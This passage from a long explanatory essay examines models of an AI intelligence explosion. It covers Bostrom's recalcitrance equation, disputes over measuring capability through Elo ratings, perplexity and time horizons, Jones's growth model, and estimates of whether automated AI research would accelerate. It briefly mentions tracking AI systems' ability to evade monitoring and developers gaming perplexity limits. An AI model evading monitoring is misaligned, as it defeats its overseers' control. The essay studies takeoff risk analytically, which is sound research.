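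In his debates with Yudkowsky from 2008 onward, Hanson made an earlier version of this objection using an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its own staff make better tools. Real companies have such loops too, but most are weak, and a tool has to help with most of the work to reach crossover. In Grace's Google example, employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, so even a search engine that answered instantly would save only that much.

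Grace illustrated the difference with a simple simulation of two projects, each starting at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and growing at the same initial pace. The project that supplies all its own inputs reaches its singularity much sooner than the one that relies on outside help, which does not reach crossover until it is as large as the world.

Extra investment may not bring crossover any sooner, because outside work improves the system but also raises the level it has to exceed. In the earlier example with constant recalcitrance, outsiders supplied 9 units of effort a year, and the system reached crossover at an intelligence of 9 after nearly six years. If outsiders supply 90 units a year, the system reaches an intelligence of 9 in about ten months, but crossover now comes at an intelligence of 90, after 6.8 years. This is a problem for step 5, because in this model a high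 ratio of effort to recalcitrance produces rapid progress without bringing crossover near.

Bostrom's definition of crossover somewhat weakens Hanson's objection. The system has to contribute more to its own improvement than outside work does, and that outside work may be much less than all the research in the world. A secret project gets little outside help after it starts, so its system has less outside work to exceed. A single project can also employ a large share of the relevant experts, as the Manhattan Project did with physicists, though Bostrom thought this unusual.

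Computing power in 2026 is widely spread, as Hanson's view would suggest, but it may be becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world overall, and that the top laboratories could hold a much larger share within a few years. Hanson's objection concerns only an explosion within a single project. If many companies' AI systems came to do most AI research, progress could accelerate across the industry without any company overtaking the rest.

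### After crossover

Whether growth after crossover is explosive depends on step 8, the claim that recalcitrance will not rise much on the way to superintelligence. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might remain low for some distance beyond crossover, perhaps until the system approached physical limits. But he based this mostly on the same reserves of text, hardware and algorithms. If developers use up those reserves before AI reaches human level, the reserves can't keep recalcitrance low afterward.

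*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, also questions step 7, the claim that effort will rise with the system's own capability. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI because designing AI is one of the many mental tasks people do. In his equation, however, intelligence is a single quantity that improves itself. If intelligence is instead a mixture of separate abilities, a system that is better at designing AI may still have to improve each ability in a different way and keep them all in the right balance.

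One reader replied that this was irrelevant, because an AI could work on several abilities at once. Doing so would preserve the feedback if the abilities that matter for research improved at similar speeds. But if a system became much better at writing code and no better at choosing experiments, its contribution to research would grow more slowly than its skill at coding.

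## What the three quantities measure

The arguments so far treat intelligence, effort and recalcitrance as numbers, but Bostrom gave no procedure for measuring any of them. A forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, objects that this leaves the equation empty. The post found no definition in any passage listed under "optimization power" in the index of *Superintelligence*. The closest was the equation itself, which relates effort to recalcitrance and the rate of change, two terms just as vague.

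### Is the equation empty?

Bostrom describes effort in words, as quality-weighted design effort. But recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so the equation fits any history, even one in which progress stops and recalcitrance becomes infinite.

Physicists define the electrical resistance of a wire in the same way, as the voltage across it divided by the current through it. No experiment could refute that definition. But physicists measure voltage and current with separate instruments, so they can check whether the resistance is the same at different voltages. Ohm's law is the claim that it is. The law holds well for a metal wire at a steady temperature but fails for the filament of a light bulb, whose resistance rises as it heats up.

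Bostrom's equation likewise makes testable predictions once someone measures effort and progress separately and proposes a rule for how recalcitrance changes. Suppose the rule is that recalcitrance stays constant, and a laboratory gains 10 points on a test from 100 researcher-years of work. It should then gain 30 points from 300 researcher-years. If it gains only 12, the rule is wrong, although the equation still holds with a recalcitrance of 25.

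Bostrom's definition weights research effort by quality, so after a disappointing year someone could defend the rule by deciding that the researchers were less skilled than they had seemed. To prevent this, forecasters have to set the weights before they see the results. They also have to choose the rule in advance, since a rule can be found to fit any finite record.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization power by how improbable an outcome would be if nothing had been optimizing for it. If only one random design in a thousand would work as well as an engineer's, the engineer has in effect picked one out of a thousand. This measure ignores how much work the result took, so an engineer who finds the design in a day scores the same as a team that needs ten years. It therefore can't serve as the numerator of Bostrom's fraction. The forum post makes a related criticism,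 that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't help anyone identify the pace of AI development. One reader suggested using "regret" instead, the gap between the payoff of the best possible strategy and that of the strategy in use. Regret also measures performance, so it suits intelligence better than effort.

Researcher-years, money and computing power are more practical measures of effort because anyone can count them without looking at the results. But these measures can differ. If a company triples its computing power and keeps the same staff, its effort triples when measured in computing power but doesn't change when measured in researcher-years.

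### Recalcitrance as a marginal cost

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman defines recalcitrance as the marginal cost of intelligence, or the work needed for the next unit at the system's current level. This can differ greatly from the average work per unit so far. Suppose the next point always takes as many units of work as the system already has points. The first 20 points then take about 200 units, an average of about 10 each, but the next point takes about 20. Dividing the project's total work by its total progress would therefore underestimate the work needed for the next point by about half.

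Hoffman writes recalcitrance as R(I), a function of intelligence alone. This assumes that two projects at the same level of intelligence face the same recalcitrance, so one that applies twice the effort will progress twice as fast. The assumption fails if that project's researchers duplicate one another's work.

Hoffman also assumes that intelligence is a type of optimization power, so the same units measure both. This implies that a system with twice the intelligence does twice the research, which is true only on some scales of intelligence. Nobody thinks, for example, that a person with an IQ of 140 does exactly twice as much research as one with an IQ of 70.

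### The same history on different scales

Chess shows how much the scale matters. Elo ratings come from a model that gives each player a strength, such that a player ten times as strong as another has ten-to-one odds of winning. The rating is a logarithm of that strength, so a tenfold increase adds 400 points. Suppose a program starts level with a human player rated 2,000 and gains 50 points a year. Leaving draws aside, its results against that player would be:

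| Year | Program's Elo rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won almost stops rising. If the programmers put in the same effort every year, recalcitrance was constant measured in Elo points, fell in proportion to 1/strength measured in odds (as in Bostrom's second worked case), and rose steeply measured in percentage points of games won. People can therefore disagree about whether recalcitrance rises or falls partly because they are using different units.

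The odds of winning at chess have a clear meaning, but Ord finds no agreement on even what kind of thing to measure for intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so it would be measured as capability per unit of input, such as data or computing power. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart the systems were.

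Bostrom's equation works well if intelligence is measured by the amount of research a system can do. The system's effort is then proportional to its intelligence by definition, so the disagreement is entirely about recalcitrance. Hoffman's use of shared units amounts to the same choice.

### Singular growth survives some changes of scale

Ord found that whether growth is singular depends much less on the scale. The earlier example of singular growth, with p = 2, reaches an intelligence of 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 and 1,000 after 0.999. On a logarithmic scale those levels are 1, 2 and 3, but the logarithm also passes every finite level before the year is over, because it rises without bound whenever intelligence does. Changing the scale relabels the levels but doesn't change when the system reaches them.

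Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. Growth is then singular on both or on neither. His test is to add up the time needed for every small gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

**t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity**

A measures capability, and f(A) is the speed of progress at each level of capability. Growth is singular if the total time to reach infinite capability is finite. For f(A) = A², starting at A = 1, the total is one year. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the total is infinite.

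Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular can become merely exponential when the same quantity is measured on a different scale. If A grows at the rate f(A) = A log A, then A grows as the exponential of an exponential, while log A grows only exponentially.

This result has limited significance because a suitable change of scale can turn any rising curve into a straight line over a finite stretch. Real growth could be singular only if it also met Ord's separate condition that generation time shrinks toward zero.

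### Infinite time between failures

Some measures reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system does one task an hour, gets 90% of them right, and improves by one percentage point a year:

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
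|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The time between failures follows the equation with p = 2 exactly. Taken alone, this measure shows a singular explosion, even though the system is only getting steadily more reliable until it makes no mistakes. Reliability and time between failures are not similar in Ord's sense because reliability can't go above 100%.

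Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from his choice of coordinates.

### Yardsticks for AI

Computational efficiency, which many recent economic models use, does not require a scale of intelligence. To show that new software is twice as efficient, researchers only have to show that it performs equally well with half the computing power. Efficiency also fits directly into the numerator of Bostrom's fraction, where it multiplies AI labour. But it may be too narrow a measure of progress. Ord doubts that present methods would produce a system that excels at everything even with unlimited computing power, because much recent progress has come from training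 on tasks whose answers a program can check. Efficiency could grow without limit while performance on other kinds of work levelled off.

Benchmark indices are broader measures that combine many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The distances between scores depend on the curve Epoch assumes between ability and test results, so a ten-point gain near the top may not represent the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain near the bottom. Epoch also uses the index to estimate software efficiency, by separating the gains due to more training computation from those due to better software. Any distortion in the index can therefore affect these estimates too.

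Measured progress also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. But an index built from a single coding benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent training has not focused on.

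METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR put the horizon at 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of ability, that update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress combined. Alternatively, the time people need may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce a horizon that grows exponentially.

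Ord notes that the time horizon resembles the mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of routine computer work in METR's tests. It might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and if it always gives the correct one a probability of a quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

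### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. He argues that their techniques mostly use intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

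Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training data. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Plotting perplexity instead of its logarithm makes little difference over such a small range.

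The earlier, flatter part of the curve shows that perplexity can miss progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. If loss measured intelligence, OpenAI's growing investment in those years would have achieved very little, and recalcitrance would have been very high. Mowshowitz instead attributes the progress of that period almost entirely to later training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

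*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, they have no direct connection to tests that people could act on, they leave out advances beyond pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

A fall in loss is also hard to interpret because the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is unknown. Some loss always remains, since even a perfect model can't always predict which name a programmer will choose for a variable. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.7, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove only a sixth. Loss could also level off near its floor while some open-ended measure of ability kept rising.

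Larsen and his co-authors add that developers could game the measure. For example, developers could surely build an extremely capable model that predicted ordinary text badly because it never used the letter Z. Larsen and his co-authors still think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a larger set of rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift it by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.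 Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Kaplan supported the first objection with scores on a capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

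GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss as one another but score 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress does not show up as lower loss, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text. If it also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for them, especially if a cap left later training and longer reasoning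 as the only ways to improve.

Kaplan would rather track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speed-up is the most relevant to Bostrom's model because it shows how close AI systems are to crossover, which neither a loss nor an index score can show.

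## The economists' version, in which ideas get harder to find

Economists had studied how progress depends on research effort long before Bostrom wrote his equation, and they could compare their theories with decades of data. Several recent models of an intelligence explosion build on a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's theory has the same structure as Bostrom's fraction, but its terms are easier to measure.

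### Jones's model

Jones was responding to theories in which research drives economic growth. They relied on Paul Romer's observation that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million office workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write their spreadsheet program only once. Many of these theories therefore predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction.

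In his alternative, improvements become harder to find as technology advances:

**growth rate of technology = δL^λ / A^β**

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If some of them repeat what others are doing, λ is below 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster.

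The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5 and the research staff stays the same size, technology's growth rate falls by 29% each time technology doubles.

In Bostrom's terms, L is research effort, and A^β is the part of recalcitrance that comes from having used up the easier ideas. Recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so it also includes duplicated work. If λ is 0.6 and a laboratory doubles its staff, recalcitrance immediately rises by 32%, even though the remaining ideas are no harder to find than before.

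Jones's fraction also gives percentage growth, whereas Bostrom's gives units gained per year. Suppose β is 0.5, and a fixed group of researchers improves a technology by 10% a year when its level is 1. When the level reaches 100, the same group improves it by only 1% a year, so ideas have become ten times harder to find in Jones's sense. But 1% of 100 is one unit a year, up from a tenth of a unit at the start, so recalcitrance per unit has fallen by nine-tenths.

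With a fixed staff, recalcitrance per unit rises only if β is above 1. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives a β of around 3 for the US economy and 0.2 for the density of computer chips.

If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. With β = 0.5, growth that starts at 6% a year falls to 3% after 33 years. For growth to stay constant, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom:

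**λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A**

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, research labour that grows 5% a year sustains technological growth of 6% a year. In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population, so technological growth depends on population growth.

Jones also considered whether better researchers could replace more researchers. He thought this unlikely for people, because education raises a researcher's productivity by a limited amount. If each year of education adds 5%, for example, the gains stop once everyone studies for 20 years. He saw AI as a possible way around this limit, since machines might replace people in producing ideas.

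### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of computing power, C. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software. Research labour is then computing power times efficiency, or L = CA, as in the models Ord describes. Substituting this into Jones's formula gives

**growth rate of software efficiency = δ(CA)^λ / A^β = δC^λ × A^(λ − β)**

Since δ and C are fixed, the growth rate can change only through A^(λ − β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls.

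With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce makes progress 52% faster, but ideas also get harder to find, which makes it 29% slower. Together, the two effects make progress about 7% faster (1.516 × 0.707), so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 and the third 5.2. Software becomes about a thousand times as efficient after 3.7 years and a million times after 5.6 years. If every doubling took six months, those gains would take five and ten years.

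Progress can therefore accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher doubles the efficiency of its software after two papers, which takes two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first, the pair also needs two months, and the pace stays the same. If it takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three, the pair needs a month and a half, and progress accelerates.

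This is the same dividing line as in the general formula dI/dt = kI^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. In the example with r = 1.2, p is 1.1, so the solution becomes infinite after about seven and a half years if the first doubling takes six months. The linear growth in Benthall's model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2, which gives r = 0.5.

Two technologies with the same r can accelerate at different rates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is again about 1.2, but each doubling takes 11% less time than the last instead of 7%. Researchers need to know λ and β separately to forecast how fast an explosion would be.

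### Estimating r from growth rates

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because the condition for steady growth can be rearranged as

**r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L**

If software efficiency has doubled every 10 months while research effort has doubled every 12, r is 1.2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison as the conventional way to judge whether the feedback loop would explode. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns seem strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty.

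Eth and Davidson define r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. When growth is steady, total research grows at the same rate as yearly research, so both definitions give the same value of r.

The calculation assumes that technology has been growing at a constant rate. If its growth is still catching up with a surge in research, the ratio is too low. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and research labour has long grown at 10% a year, which gives technological growth of 12%. Investors then become excited, and research labour starts growing at 30% a year. Technology would eventually grow at 36% a year, but not immediately:

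| Years after the surge | Growth of technology | Growth of research labour | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 27% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Long run | 36% | 30% | 1.20 |

Even ten years after the surge, someone using this method would wrongly conclude that the loop could not accelerate. If research slowed suddenly, they would make the opposite error. This matters for AI because investment in it has grown so unevenly.

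The method also assumes that L includes everything that drove the progress. If researchers also needed more chips for their experiments, counting only people overstates r. It further assumes that AI labour will contribute to research the same way human labour did, and that λ and β will keep their past values.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate for AI software

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between two figures for language models. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

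To estimate r, they also needed the growth of research effort. For computer vision, Epoch used the number of researchers in the field and obtained a median of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson gave this more weight than the estimates for other kinds of software:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
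| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is particularly rough. Across many types of algorithm, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while US employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, but few of those programmers were trying to invent better algorithms.

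Good data are scarce for the other areas too. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software research over time are uncommon. The vision estimate also concerns training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently each one runs, which may improve at a different rate.

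Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. Combining better training algorithms with other gains, such as faster ways of running a model and better methods of using it after training, might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new capabilities, which most measurements of efficiency leave out, might double it again. With these adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

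They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, which let researchers run more experiments and look for algorithms that work only at larger scales. The size of this reduction is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that allowing for scarce computing power could cut effective returns to about a third, which would put them below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried two ways of estimating how well researchers can substitute for computing power and got conflicting results.

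The range from 0.5 to 2 covers very different futures. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month and no work is duplicated, so λ is 1:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 13 times as efficient after a year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 46 times as efficient after a year |
| 1 | the same | 4,096 times as efficient after a year |
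| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | infinite after 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | infinite after 3.4 months |

Real software would hit some limit first, so r would have to fall eventually. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit just above human level, and they consider an explosion "at least decently likely". But the proportional midpoint of their range is exactly 1, and the estimates don't favour either side very strongly. The table also shows that an r below 1 does not rule out rapid progress. Eth and Davidson note that with r at 0.7, AI could improve for about a year at roughly the pace of early 2025, when chips and spending were also growing.

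They also acknowledge that the formula itself could be wrong. They find it plausible because researchers tend to find easier ideas first, and because a good idea often improves software by some percentage. Many technologies become cheaper by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, which fits a similar formula, but that evidence is more about manufacturing than research.

Another problem is how to count new capabilities. Eth and Davidson treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of extra copies of a worse one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. An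 estimate of r for efficiency alone would then leave out part of the feedback.

### Several technologies at once

Jones's formula describes a single technology, but AI could also improve the chips it runs on and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

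Two technologies can explode together even if neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip design, and r is 0.6 for each. Suppose also that better chips immediately replace the old ones, so research labour is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance.

If only software improves, a 10% increase in research labour eventually makes software about 6% more efficient. This adds 6% to the AI workforce, which yields a further gain of 3.6%, then 2.2%, and so on until the gains fade out. If chips improve too, the same 10% increase makes software 6% more efficient and chips 6% faster, which together add about 12% to the workforce. This exceeds the initial 10% increase, so progress accelerates.

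In this example, the two values of r add up, and growth explodes if their sum exceeds 1. The general condition uses a matrix with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% improvement in one technology speeds up the yearly gains in another, or in itself. Growth explodes if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all these effects, exceeds 1. If λ is 1 in the example, each technology has an effect of only one third on itself but 1 on the other, so the dominant eigenvalue is four thirds.

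Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which better technology raises output, which pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, so the result depends on the pace of automation as well as on r.

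Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would, on its own, keep progress accelerating: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for more chip production. These figures are judgements, not calculations from the model. The software loop has the lowest odds but could be the fastest, because it doesn't depend on building new factories. A high chance of eventual acceleration is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff.

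### Measuring the strength of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the process as a diagram in which each arrow connects a cause to an effect. An arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect when the cause rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it.

For AI research with a fixed amount of computing power, they reduce the condition for acceleration to three factors:

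**return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

The return to research is r. In the simple model of full automation, software that is 1% more efficient supplies 1% more research labour, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and progress accelerates if r > 1. When people still do much of the work, the same improvement may raise research effort by only 0.5%. If r is 1.2, the product of all three factors is then only 0.6, and the loop cannot sustain acceleration on its own. If better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, the other two factors could multiply to more than 1, and progress could accelerate even with r below 1.

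Cunningham and colleagues use this condition to check roughly how close AI companies are to meeting it. Algorithmic efficiency had been growing about threefold a year, and so had research staff and computing power for experiments, which makes r about 1. A threefold increase in training computation adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which they put at an increase of about 15% per point.

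They then compare this with an optimistic estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, although the effect per point was probably rising.

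This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which a gain of 9% would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower r and raise the threshold.

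The loop's strength can also change as AI improves. Suppose training consists of two procedures that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient cuts the total computation by 45%, but even unlimited improvement to it could not cut the original total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows unless AI also learns to improve the other procedure.

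They think progress is more likely to accelerate first in narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, where a program can easily check the results. AI could then become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at most other work. Some of those improvements might later help with broader abilities, for example if AI found a way for models to learn from far less data.

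## Whether past technologies fit the model

Most estimates of r for AI software rely on Jones's formula and only a decade or two of data. If the formula describes research in general, it should also fit older technologies with longer records. More research effort should speed up progress, so λ should be above zero. Progress should also get harder as a technology advances, so β should be above zero.

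Economists have good evidence that progress per researcher has fallen in many fields. Their evidence that the researchers caused the progress is much weaker.

### Falling research productivity

Jones collected data on several technologies with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their 2017 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity is the inverse of recalcitrance, with progress measured in percentages, so it halves when the same growth rate takes twice as many researchers. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version of the paper in 2020.

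To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A field that spends $100 million when such graduates earn $50,000 has 2,000 "effective" researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment. This method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if employers pay them less.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Other fields show similar declines:

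| Area | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | 6.3 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | – |
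| Breast cancer survival | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | – |

For the two diseases, effort is measured by the number of publications on clinical trials, and progress by years of life saved. The table gives no β for medicine because those measures of progress are not percentage growth rates.

Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double that often to keep the economy growing at the same rate. Bloom and his co-authors also examined companies listed on the US stock market, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough measure of new ideas. Research productivity fell at more than 85% of the companies sampled.

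The decline was not always steady. For cancer, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas may at first get easier to find. Bostrom's jigsaw comparison allows for such changes, but Jones's formula with a fixed β does not.

Research could also get harder within each technology without getting harder overall, because people keep inventing new technologies. Electric motors replaced steam engines, for example, and semiconductors came later. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across the whole economy partly to check this. They found that it fell sharply, whereas it would have stayed level if new inventions had fully made up for the declines within each field.

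### Percentages and units

Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea, and acknowledge that a title about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve might be more accurate. According to an OECD account of the debate, this choice of measure is central to the dispute.

For chips, the result depends on whether progress is measured in doublings or in transistors. Each doubling took far more work by 2014 than in 1971, so recalcitrance per doubling rose. But doubling every two years for those 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If research effort rose only 18-fold, each researcher in 2014 was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as a researcher in 1971, so recalcitrance per transistor fell.

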